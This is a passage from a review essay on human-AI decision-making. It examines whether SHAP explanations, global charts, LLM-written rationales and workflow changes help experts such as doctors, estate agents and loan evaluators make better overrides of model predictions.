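| Seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
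| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, they predicted the model's output for new applicants. Out of eight questions, the supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. They had learned something, but much less than they thought. The online group ended with a lower opinion of their understanding than before they saw any SHAP values.

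Chromik and colleagues attribute part of the illusion to the simplicity of SHAP values, which hide how features interact. But no group received a global explanation, so the experiment can't show that one would have corrected the illusion. It also had no group that took the test without SHAP values. Domain experts might have learned more about the model, but they may be just as prone to overconfidence. The fashion retailers knew their trade well and still overruled a simple formula too often.

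### Spotting what a recommender misses

*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) compared local explanations, global explanations and both together in a system that recommended research papers to computer scientists. A local explanation listed two to four terms that had led the system to recommend a paper, and the global one listed the terms with the most weight overall. Both kinds of explanation used weights from a linear model, not SHAP values.

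Radensky and colleagues ran two studies, each with 30 researchers. In the first, participants who had both local and global explanations felt better able to say how the system should improve, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The second study tested performance by asking participants to judge which of six recommended papers were irrelevant, and then to guess which of three further papers the system would wrongly rank last. Their scores did not differ significantly between the three displays.

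Some differences in speed appeared on one of the two topics, misinformation on social media. The system had learned from papers about the coronavirus, so it undervalued papers on other kinds of misinformation. People who saw only the global explanation answered the question about undervalued papers faster than people who saw both, probably because the global list made the system's preference for "covid" obvious, while someone with local explanations had to infer it from several papers. People with both explanations were also slower to judge the six recommendations than people with either one alone.

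These comparisons involved only seven or eight people per display, and Radensky and colleagues had not planned them in advance. The second topic did not show the same differences, and a follow-up with time limits did not confirm them. Still, the example helps show what a global view could add. Someone looking for cases that a model misses needs to know what the model favours in general, because they may never open an explanation of those cases.

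### Healthcare workers repair a diabetes model

Repairing a model takes more than knowing which features it uses. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 healthcare workers to improve a diabetes prediction model by changing its training data. Most were under 30, but 54 had at least three years' experience. The data came from 768 patients and contained outliers and many suspicious zeros. Participants had 15 minutes, during which they could remove features, exclude patients with extreme values or accept automatic corrections, then retrain the model and see its new accuracy.

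One group saw global explanations of the model, namely a SHAP ranking of risk factors and a list of decision rules. A second group saw descriptions of the data, including the distribution of each feature and warnings about its quality. A third group saw all of this.

In the third group, 89% of people raised the model's accuracy, and the group's models were significantly more accurate than those of the model-view group (p = 0.001) and the data-view group (p = 0.004). The success rates of the other two groups are uncertain. The paper gives 59% for the 25 people with the data view and 40% for the 27 with the model view, but these percentages fit the group sizes only if they are swapped. These two groups' models did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.10).

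Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers suggest why the SHAP ranking wasn't enough. Sixteen agreed that global explanations were insufficient on their own and gave them nothing to act on. They preferred to judge a risk factor's importance from their clinical knowledge. One participant watched the accuracy rise and the explanations change, but said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher." A ranking can show that the model relies on a measurement, but to repair the data, people also need to know that many of the recorded values are wrong.

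The experiment had no group without explanations, so the SHAP ranking may have helped a little or not at all. The people who saw everything also spent longer on the dashboard and found the task more demanding, yet they scored no better on a test of their understanding of the system. Since the screen showed the new accuracy after each attempt, some may have improved the model by trial and error. No participant had to decide whether to accept a prediction about a particular patient.

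### Data scientists with SHAP plots

In many organisations, data scientists check the model before doctors or fraud analysts use it. They are experts in machine learning rather than in the model's subject. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, along with local and global explanations. Five worked with SHAP, and six worked with a model whose effects they could read directly. The researchers had planted several problems in the data.

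| Planted problem | Noticed by |
| --- | --- |
| An age of 38 filled in for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The same kind of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

The data scientists had more help than they would get at work, because the researchers asked them directly about each of these features. Most of them still didn't identify why predicted income jumps at exactly age 38, though a plot of age across all cases would show the jump. The counts cover both tools, so they don't measure how well SHAP worked alone.

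Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, even with a tutorial. They leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it. Many did so even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations, though more experienced participants were less likely to.

A later study suggests that experienced users make their own mistakes with SHAP. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The novices based their whole account of the model on the plots and rarely checked them against the data. The experts began with their own hypotheses, skimmed the plots and often ignored them. Several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came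 from the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished between problems with SHAP, the data and the model. By dismissing the explanation, the others risked overlooking a fault that it had helped to expose.

On ten questions about the model and data, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Both groups were confident, at about 6 on a seven-point scale. The novices preferred simple bar charts, which the experts distrusted. The experts preferred denser displays, such as plots of how predictions change with a feature, because they could look for patterns in them themselves. Such displays are better suited to finding a fault like the one with calcium, but the novices found them cluttered and tended to misread them at first.

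Misreading a global plot can affect how someone judges a single case. One novice recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, the reverse of what happened, and then decided that an individual prediction made sense because it fitted that pattern.

### Global charts and individual overrides

A global chart could improve overrides if it helped a doctor notice that the model relies heavily on a measurement she knows is unreliable for this patient. It could also make overrides worse. The employment counsellors who saw that a degree had raised a graduate's predicted risk made less accurate decisions, and a chart that ranked education highly might have encouraged the same mistake with every graduate.

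None of the studies above isolates the effect of global SHAP charts on experts' case-by-case overrides. That would require giving experts the same cases and predictions with and without the global chart, and there may be no such experiment yet. *EXMOS* measured the accuracy of retrained models, and the studies of data scientists tested whether people could interpret a model. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation for clinical decision support. It warns that explanations can lead to over-reliance but doesn't single out global charts.

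Experts' preferences don't show whether global explanations help them overrule a model well, and the preferences conflict across studies. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), clinicians reviewed three patient cases with several kinds of explanation and gave global SHAP plots the highest rating for clarity and usefulness, 4.5 out of 5. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts need from explanations under European data-protection law, some participants found global SHAP completely unhelpful for understanding a decision, while most found local SHAP helpful to some degree. The two groups may have wanted explanations for different purposes.

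In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023), most of the 50 lay participants also preferred global explanations, in this case of a model that predicts heart disease. But these global explanations included a local one, because they listed every rule that leads to a high-risk prediction and then named the rule that applied to the patient.

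## When does an expert with an explained model outperform either alone?

People usually do better with a model's help than without it, but the pair usually does worse than whichever of the two is more accurate alone. Explanations have not reliably changed this. The pair seems most likely to outperform both when the expert knows something the model doesn't, can check the model's answers, understands the subject, and knows which decisions to leave to the model. Much of the support for these conditions comes from theory or from studies of lay participants. Two experiments tested SHAP with professionals, but they mainly concern the choice of which decisions to leave to the model.

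### The pooled evidence

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scales, it used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

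People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) explains why the first comparison is a weak test. If the AI is more accurate than the people, they can improve just by accepting everything it recommends, as the anaesthesiologists who predicted low blood oxygen could have done.

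People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did considerably worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier paper, where the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

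| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A simpler reading of these figures is that people started too far behind the AI on the reviews to catch up. The AI raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews and by only nine on the birds, but on the reviews they had started 18 points behind it.

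Seeing an explanation made no significant difference to the pooled results. This is weak evidence about SHAP values, because the analysis covered every kind of explanation and mostly compared different experiments. Still, it doesn't support the idea that adding an explanation is enough to make a person and a model together outperform either alone.

A later meta-analysis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same overall pattern for generative AI. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the results, and the October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. That finding doesn't transfer easily to SHAP charts, since the analysis excluded simple predictive models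 and tested many factors without correcting for multiple comparisons.

Explanations may work better when people find out which answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded whether participants in the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis received such feedback. The table covers only the results with explanations.

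| | Number of results | Together, compared with the better one alone | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

With feedback, people could learn what explanations tend to look like when the AI is wrong. But participants received feedback in only ten of the 74 papers, and none of those ten randomly varied whether people received it, so the difference may come from the tasks. The typical experiment had about 30 decisions in one session with no feedback. The fraud analysts and employment counsellors also worked without it.

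### Knowing something the model doesn't

An expert can improve on an accurate model by using information the model lacks. Suppose a model predicts which patients will need a blood transfusion during surgery. For 1,000 patients with similar records, it estimates a 10% risk and recommends ordering no blood. None of the records lists a blood thinner, but 100 of the patients take one that another clinic prescribed. Sixty-four of those 100 will need a transfusion, compared with 36 of the other 900.

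The model's estimate is right for the group, since 100 of the 1,000 patients will need blood. A doctor who asks patients about their medicines can still do better. If she orders blood for the 100 who take the drug and follows the model for everyone else, she makes 64 productive overrides and 36 harmful ones. The number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 928.

This works only if she limits her overrides to the patients her information concerns. Suppose she also orders blood for 50 of the others, out of general caution. About two of them will need it and 48 won't, so she ends up with 882 correct decisions, fewer than the model alone. (The extra orders might still be worthwhile if unused blood costs much less than a missed transfusion.)

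A SHAP chart can't show a drug that is missing from the record, but it can help the doctor work out whether the model has already taken the drug into account. A bar labelled "blood thinner: none recorded" means that it hasn't. If the label said "blood thinner: yes" and the predicted risk was still low, she would have less reason to overrule the model, because doing so on account of the drug would count it twice.

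Some research supports this use of explanations. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), cited in Guo and Spiess's *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (2026), found that showing people an algorithm's features reduced a bias in how they weighted its advice when they had information of their own.

The transfusion case is hypothetical, but experts often have information that a model lacks. Doctors knew how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma, and the child-welfare staff could hear the caller. Fraud analysts may have had less to add, since Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the analysts and the model relied on the same signals. None of this shows that SHAP values help experts use what they know.

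### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they help the person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is an AI that says a maze has a way out. A person can either trust the AI or search for the way out, which takes a long time. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check it in seconds. This check can confirm the answer but not refute it, because the maze may have another way out even if the drawn route runs through a wall.

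Even a poor model can be useful if a person can verify its answers. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible answers, and a person is right 80% of the time while an AI is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and solves the remaining 90% of cases herself. Her accuracy rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five of them, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In the other 24, the explanations did not let people check the answer. People with AI still outperformed both in three of those, but they also did so without the explanations. Most of the 24 used feature importance, including the SHAP experiments with students and fraud analysts.

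The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable. Also, four of the five successes were question-answering tasks and the fifth was a maze. These tasks have little in common with deciding whether a customer is honest.

A list of feature weights rarely shows whether a prediction is right. The AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds plausible, as when a fraud model flags a customer who has just moved house. It can also reach a correct answer for a bad reason, and a person who rejects the reason may also reject the answer. Someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the case from scratch. Some predictions also can't be checked when the decision is made. A fraud analyst might be able to phone the customer, but a counsellor can't check today whether a jobseeker will still be unemployed in a year.

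*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested how the difficulty of a decision changes the effect of an explanation. The 200 participants were lay people with university degrees, and the explanations were LIME highlights rather than SHAP values. Participants read short biographies and chose one of five professions for each while seeing the AI's prediction. About half of them also saw which words had influenced the prediction.

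The researchers chose 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no help. If $a$ is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

$$d=1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8},$$

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people spread evenly over the five professions. The scores ran from 0.10, where 92% of people chose the same answer, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

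Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as the decisions became harder. For the hardest decisions, explanations may have increased over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations of a model's workings help only when people can easily find the answer themselves. The analysis left out cases where the AI was right, so we can't tell whether people with explanations were better at judging the AI or just more sceptical of it on easy questions.

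An earlier maze experiment seems to contradict this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not in easy or medium ones. In an exploratory analysis of the hard mazes, people were also more accurate with explanations than with the prediction alone.

Zhang and colleagues point out that "hard" means different things in the two experiments. A hard maze takes more effort but has one clear solution, so a drawn route saves a lot of work. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but several answers seem plausible, and highlighted words don't show which is right. Difficult medical images tend to resemble hard biographies, because the picture is no more complex than usual but the diagnosis is less clear. The same is probably true of many borderline fraud cases.

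### Knowing the subject

People need some knowledge of a subject to judge whether a model's reasons make sense. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature contributions helped participants rely on the model more appropriately in the task they knew more about, but not in the other task. According to Fok and Weld's list, neither task produced complementarity, meaning that the person and model together did not outperform the better of the two alone.

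Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, listened to people thinking aloud to find out how they use what they know. The 26 participants were mostly experienced with machine learning, but they were not experts in the tasks, which were to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 or to identify a profession from a biography. They relied on three kinds of intuition to overrule the AI:

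- About the outcome: one participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some drivers earn a lot.
- About features: participants objected when the AI gave age or education a weight that seemed wrong.
- About the AI's limits: participants discounted predictions that seemed to depend on gender, or that concerned unusual cases.

Participants first decided 16 cases alone. They then decided the same cases with the AI's predictions, half of them with LIME feature weights and half with two similar cases from the training data. For each similar case, they saw the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the AI was right on only 62.5% of the cases.

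| Accuracy | People alone | With feature weights | With similar cases | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Professions | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

When the explanations showed similar cases, people working with the model outperformed both the model alone and people alone in both tasks, though the experiment was small and Chen and colleagues treat the figures as exploratory. People shown feature weights did not do significantly better than people deciding alone.

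If participants had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they kept their right answer only 13 of 31 times when shown feature weights, compared with 24 of 38 times when shown similar cases. Some who felt unsure looked for a flaw in the explanation, found none and accepted the prediction. Others disagreed with the highlighted words but still accepted the prediction.

The experiment had no prediction-only condition, so the prediction itself may have led people to abandon their answers, whatever explanation came with it. The similar cases also included the true answers for other people, which feature weights never do. If the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, participants had good reason to doubt it this time. The advantage may therefore come from extra information about the AI's reliability rather than from a better explanation of its reasoning.

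There is less evidence from professionals. Chen and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare workers by Cheng and Chouldechova, who found that less experienced workers followed risk scores more closely, while senior workers did more of their own checking. This suggests that experience affects how people use a score, but not that explanations help experienced workers more.

### Knowing when to hand over the decision

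Fok and Weld argue that people should rely on whoever is more likely to be right, and that researchers shouldn't judge this reliance by the outcome of each case. If a doctor is right 60% of the time and a model is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for her to defer to the model when she is unsure, even if it turns out to be wrong that time. But if she always defers, the two together can't outperform the model alone. To do better, she has to recognise the cases where she is the better judge, as an experienced photographer does when overriding a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

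In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) tested whether SHAP helps professionals recognise such cases. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants chose whether to predict the outcome of each case themselves or hand it over to the model for good. The experiments therefore measured delegation rather than overrides.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of four apartments from eight characteristics. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the listing price. Before they began, one group saw global SHAP plots of how each characteristic affected the model's prices, with local SHAP values for three example apartments. The other group saw the examples and predictions without SHAP values. Neither group saw explanations for the apartments they had to price.

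The table leaves out one apartment per agent, for which the agent had to decide about delegation before seeing its characteristics.

| | No SHAP | With SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate estimates that agents expected to make | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Accurate estimates that agents made | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments handed to the model | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments that agents kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
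| Average error on apartments handed over | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error on all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

Agents in both groups were far too confident, but those who had seen SHAP plots were less so. They handed more apartments over to the model, and the average error of agent and model together fell by 45%. The two groups did not differ significantly in their own accuracy (p = 0.22) or in their opinion of the model's accuracy (p = 0.21).

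Handing over more apartments explains only part of the improvement. If the SHAP group had handed over 54% of the apartments but made the same average errors as the other group on both kept and handed-over apartments, the overall error would have been about €290,000. Von Zahn and colleagues attribute much of the rest to better choices about which apartments to keep. They support this by showing no benefit from SHAP on apartments where agents had to decide blind. That check is imprecise, because the difference between the blind and informed decisions was not significant at the 5% level.

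The estate agents who saw SHAP explanations did not outperform the model alone. Their average error was €183,929, compared with €113,524 for the model, and most agents would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its estimate. Always choosing the more accurate of the agent's and the model's estimates would have given an average error of €92,450, so the agents' knowledge could have reduced the model's error by at most 19%.

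The second experiment, in April 2025, used data from 152 of the 200 finance and insurance workers recruited. Participants predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans, half of which had ended in default. SHAP plots reduced participants' overconfidence from 11.8 percentage points to 4.2 and increased the share of loans they delegated to the model from 53.5% to 59.1%. With the plots, the combined accuracy of person and model rose from 63.2% to 66.0% (p = 0.042). The model alone was probably still more accurate, because the researchers describe a threshold of 70% as just above its average accuracy.

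This experiment also recorded confidence for each loan. An earlier group had judged the loans without help, which showed which ones people find hard.

| | Unaided accuracy of the earlier group | Confidence without SHAP | Confidence with SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans that people judge badly | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Loans that people judge well | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

Confidence fell more on the loans that people judge badly, where they had been overconfident. It also fell on the loans they judge well, although they were already too cautious about those. The delegation rate rose significantly only for the loans that people judge badly.

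The drop in confidence occurred mainly among participants who said the model's approach differed from their own. Von Zahn and colleagues think the plots drew their attention to aspects of the task they had overlooked. But no group in the experiments saw random or irrelevant plots, so perhaps any complicated display would have lowered confidence. Lower confidence improves self-knowledge only in people who start out overconfident, as both groups of participants did.

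### Choosing which features to show

Most SHAP panels have room for only a few features. Guo and Spiess studied mathematically which features software should show when the reader can't take in all of them. In their model, the software has access to every feature of a case but shows only a limited number. The reader uses those to estimate the rest and then decides, without seeing a prediction.

The best feature to show depends on how the reader interprets it. A naive reader takes the feature at face value, while a sophisticated reader also asks why the software chose it. Suppose a patient may have a minor risk factor worth 1 point and a major one worth 9. Half of all patients have each factor, independently of the other, and the screen can show only one. The software could always show the major factor, or it could use a kind of code, showing the minor factor if the patient has exactly one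 of the two and the major factor otherwise.

| The patient has | The coded screen shows | A sophisticated reader infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither factor | Major factor: no | Minor factor: no |
| The minor factor only | Minor factor: yes | Major factor: no |
| The major factor only | Minor factor: no | Major factor: yes |
| Both factors | Major factor: yes | Minor factor: yes |

A sophisticated reader who knows the code always works out both factors, so their average squared error is 0. A naive reader sees only the minor factor half of the time, and then has to guess 4.5 points for the major one. The naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the software always shows the major factor. This gap grows without limit as the major factor's point value increases.

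Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, because sophisticated readers do at least as well with the same display, and finding the best display for sophisticated readers can take an impractical amount of computation. In a special case with independent yes-or-no features, the best display for naive readers shows the features that differ most from their average. A SHAP panel that shows the largest bars follows a similar rule when the model is linear and the features are independent, because the bars then grow with that difference.

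Showing more features can make decisions worse. A large floor area suggests a high price, so it may mislead a reader about a large house that is cheap for reasons the screen doesn't show. Guo and Spiess ran a simulation with naive readers and data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home more than halved the error compared with showing the same features for every home. It also produced less error than showing all 43 features other than the price.

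No people took part, and a real SHAP panel appears beside a prediction that already reflects every feature, so the reader has less to infer. The distinction between naive and sophisticated readers still matters with a real panel. A counsellor who forgot that the employment service's panel left out risk-lowering features for high-risk predictions could conclude that nothing counted in the jobseeker's favour.

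### When the conditions conflict

A display that helps with one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. An unfamiliar feature may tell experts something new, but they have less knowledge to check it against than they have for a familiar feature, which they have probably already considered. Similarly, explanations gave the lay participants who classified biographies the most protection on the decisions they could most easily have made without help.

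Disagreeing with the model's reasoning can also help or hurt decisions. The finance workers who noticed that the model reasoned differently from them became less confident and handed it more of the loans they judged badly. When the employment counsellors disputed a feature, their overrides tended to be worse. The finance workers could only keep a case or hand it over, whereas the counsellors saw the prediction and could act on their objection to one feature.

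Self-doubt helps an expert who is usually wrong, but it can keep an expert who has information the model lacks from acting on it. The doctor who knows about the unrecorded blood thinner needs enough confidence to overrule the model for those 100 patients. If global SHAP plots made her doubt her judgement in general, she might stop making harmful overrides, but she might also stop making the 64 productive ones.

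A better model also leaves the expert with less to add. If the hospital linked its records to pharmacy data, the model would have the blood thinner as an input and get all 928 decisions right by itself. The doctor could then no longer improve the decisions by asking about medicines, and any overrides she made out of general caution would make them less accurate.

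## Which changes to the display or the workflow lead to better overrides?

No change to the display or the workflow has reliably led experts to overrule more wrong recommendations and fewer right ones. Showing people how the model performed on similar past cases is promising, as is showing loan evaluators the factors behind a recommendation. Reasons written by a language model often made people follow the model more, including when it was wrong. Asking physicians to judge each case before seeing the AI's answer did not help them overrule a failing system. None of these experiments is known to have used SHAP values, so they suggest how to design a SHAP display but don't show how well it would work.

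### Reasons written by a language model

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested rationales written by a language model in a field experiment with 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 decisions about 48 innovations. The experiment compared screening without AI, with an unexplained pass-or-fail recommendation, and with a recommendation and a written rationale.

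*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that 72 experts and 156 community members evaluated entries from a global health competition run by MIT Solve. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, produced the recommendations and the rationales.

Evaluators did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Rationales made evaluators follow the AI more than unexplained recommendations did, but their decisions were no better. Lane and colleagues found signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

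In the earlier paper, the extra agreement came from subjective criteria, where evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. On objective criteria, which they could check against the entry, the rationale made no significant difference. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts. The rationales therefore seem to have had the most influence where evaluators could least easily check them.

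Unlike SHAP values, GPT-4's rationales are plausible justifications that do not necessarily give the reasons that determined its recommendation. Innovation screening also has no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't separate productive overrides from harmful ones.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) had 320 lay participants predict people's incomes or whether pupils would pass a course, both tasks with known answers. Some saw only a language model's prediction. Others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

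Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. The explanations therefore seem to have prevented some helpful overrides as well as some harmful ones. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, so a lack of feedback can't explain why the explanations failed to help.

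### When written reasons helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* shows that the effect of written reasons can depend on the task, though it did not test SHAP. University students solved visual puzzles in one experiment and logic questions from the American law-school admission test in another. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each.

Each display had 20 participants, so each group saw 80 wrong AI answers and 120 right ones. The published percentages give these totals:

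| Task and display | Productive overrides (80 possible) | Harmful overrides (120 possible) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 13 | 19 | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 30 | 29 | 60.5% |
| Logic, prediction only | 22 | 45 | 48.5% |
| Logic, AI-written explanation | 38 | 13 | 72.5% |
| Logic, expert-written explanation | 29 | 38 | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 28 | 54 | 47.0% |

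On the puzzles, participants corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw an explanation and 37.5% when they saw the AI's estimated probability for each option. However, the paper's August 2026 revision reports that error correction did not differ significantly across the four AI displays (p = 0.055). According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version presented its findings as a "Persuasion Paradox". The revision has a more neutral title.

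The comparison is also weak because the explanations and the probabilities came from different AI models, so one group may have faced errors that were easier to spot. People who saw probabilities also made harmful overrides more often, which cancelled out most of their advantage.

On the logic questions, participants made more productive overrides and fewer harmful ones with AI-written explanations than with the prediction alone. With the explanations, they were also more accurate than the AI, which got 60% right. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer, since a reader can test an argument about a short text by rereading the text.

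Written reasons can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In a third experiment, 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed with the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

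### Loan evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons

The most encouraging workplace result comes from a field experiment in lending. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The experiment varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations, the evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone.

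Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that showing the algorithm's rationale hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective. Evaluators working with the algorithm rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more borrowers who later defaulted. This suggests that they judged applicants better rather than just being more lenient.

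According to the article, the loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. But the experiment did not compare evaluators who received this encouragement with evaluators who did not, so it provides no evidence that telling experts to be sceptical works. Lu also warned that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

The useful overrides tended to occur when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors it highlighted. For example, if it recommends rejecting an applicant but most of the highlighted factors count in the applicant's favour, an evaluator has a reason to look more closely, even if she has no strong opinion of her own. Differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm decided led to more disagreement but did not make the collaboration more valuable. Similarly, the employment counsellors' objections to how the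 model treated graduates did not lead to better decisions.

It is unclear whether SHAP values would help in the same way. Lu described the rationale as the algorithm's "key explanatory signals", not as SHAP values. The bars in a complete SHAP chart always add up to the model's output, so they can't contradict the score. An apparent contradiction could arise because the panel leaves out some of the bars, so it would be weak evidence that the prediction is wrong. A more useful warning sign would be a bar that conflicts with the value beside it, such as one showing that a long record of punctual payments raises the predicted risk of default.

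The amount of other information evaluators have may also matter. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators with both extensive information and the machine's explanations reduced defaults compared with the machine's decisions alone, but explanations without the extensive information were not enough. Lu and Zhang think the combination prompted evaluators to reconsider details they had overlooked. The two lending papers share two researchers and a similar design, so they may not be independent evidence.

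### Judging the case before seeing the answer

If experts see the AI's answer first, they may look only for evidence that supports it. One remedy is to make them commit to a judgement before the answer appears. This is an example of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that such measures can reduce over-reliance, but its participants were lay people.

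Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that gave no explanations. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing the sound. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

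The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten sounds. It was right on nine sounds in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and there were only two options, so the physicians' accuracy equals the share of wrong answers they overruled. Physicians who judged first overruled 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first overruled 65%. A rough 95% interval for this difference runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The result doesn't show that judging first is harmful, but it doesn't support using it as a safeguard against a failing AI. Over all four blocks, the two groups were about equally accurate (p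 = 0.72).

The group that judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. In the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, so after seeing the AI's advice they abandoned correct diagnoses more often than they fixed wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

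Harmful overrides were also a problem. In the first block, the AI alone would have been right on 90% of the sounds, nine percentage points more than the physicians who used it. On average, each physician made nearly one more harmful override than productive override in ten decisions.

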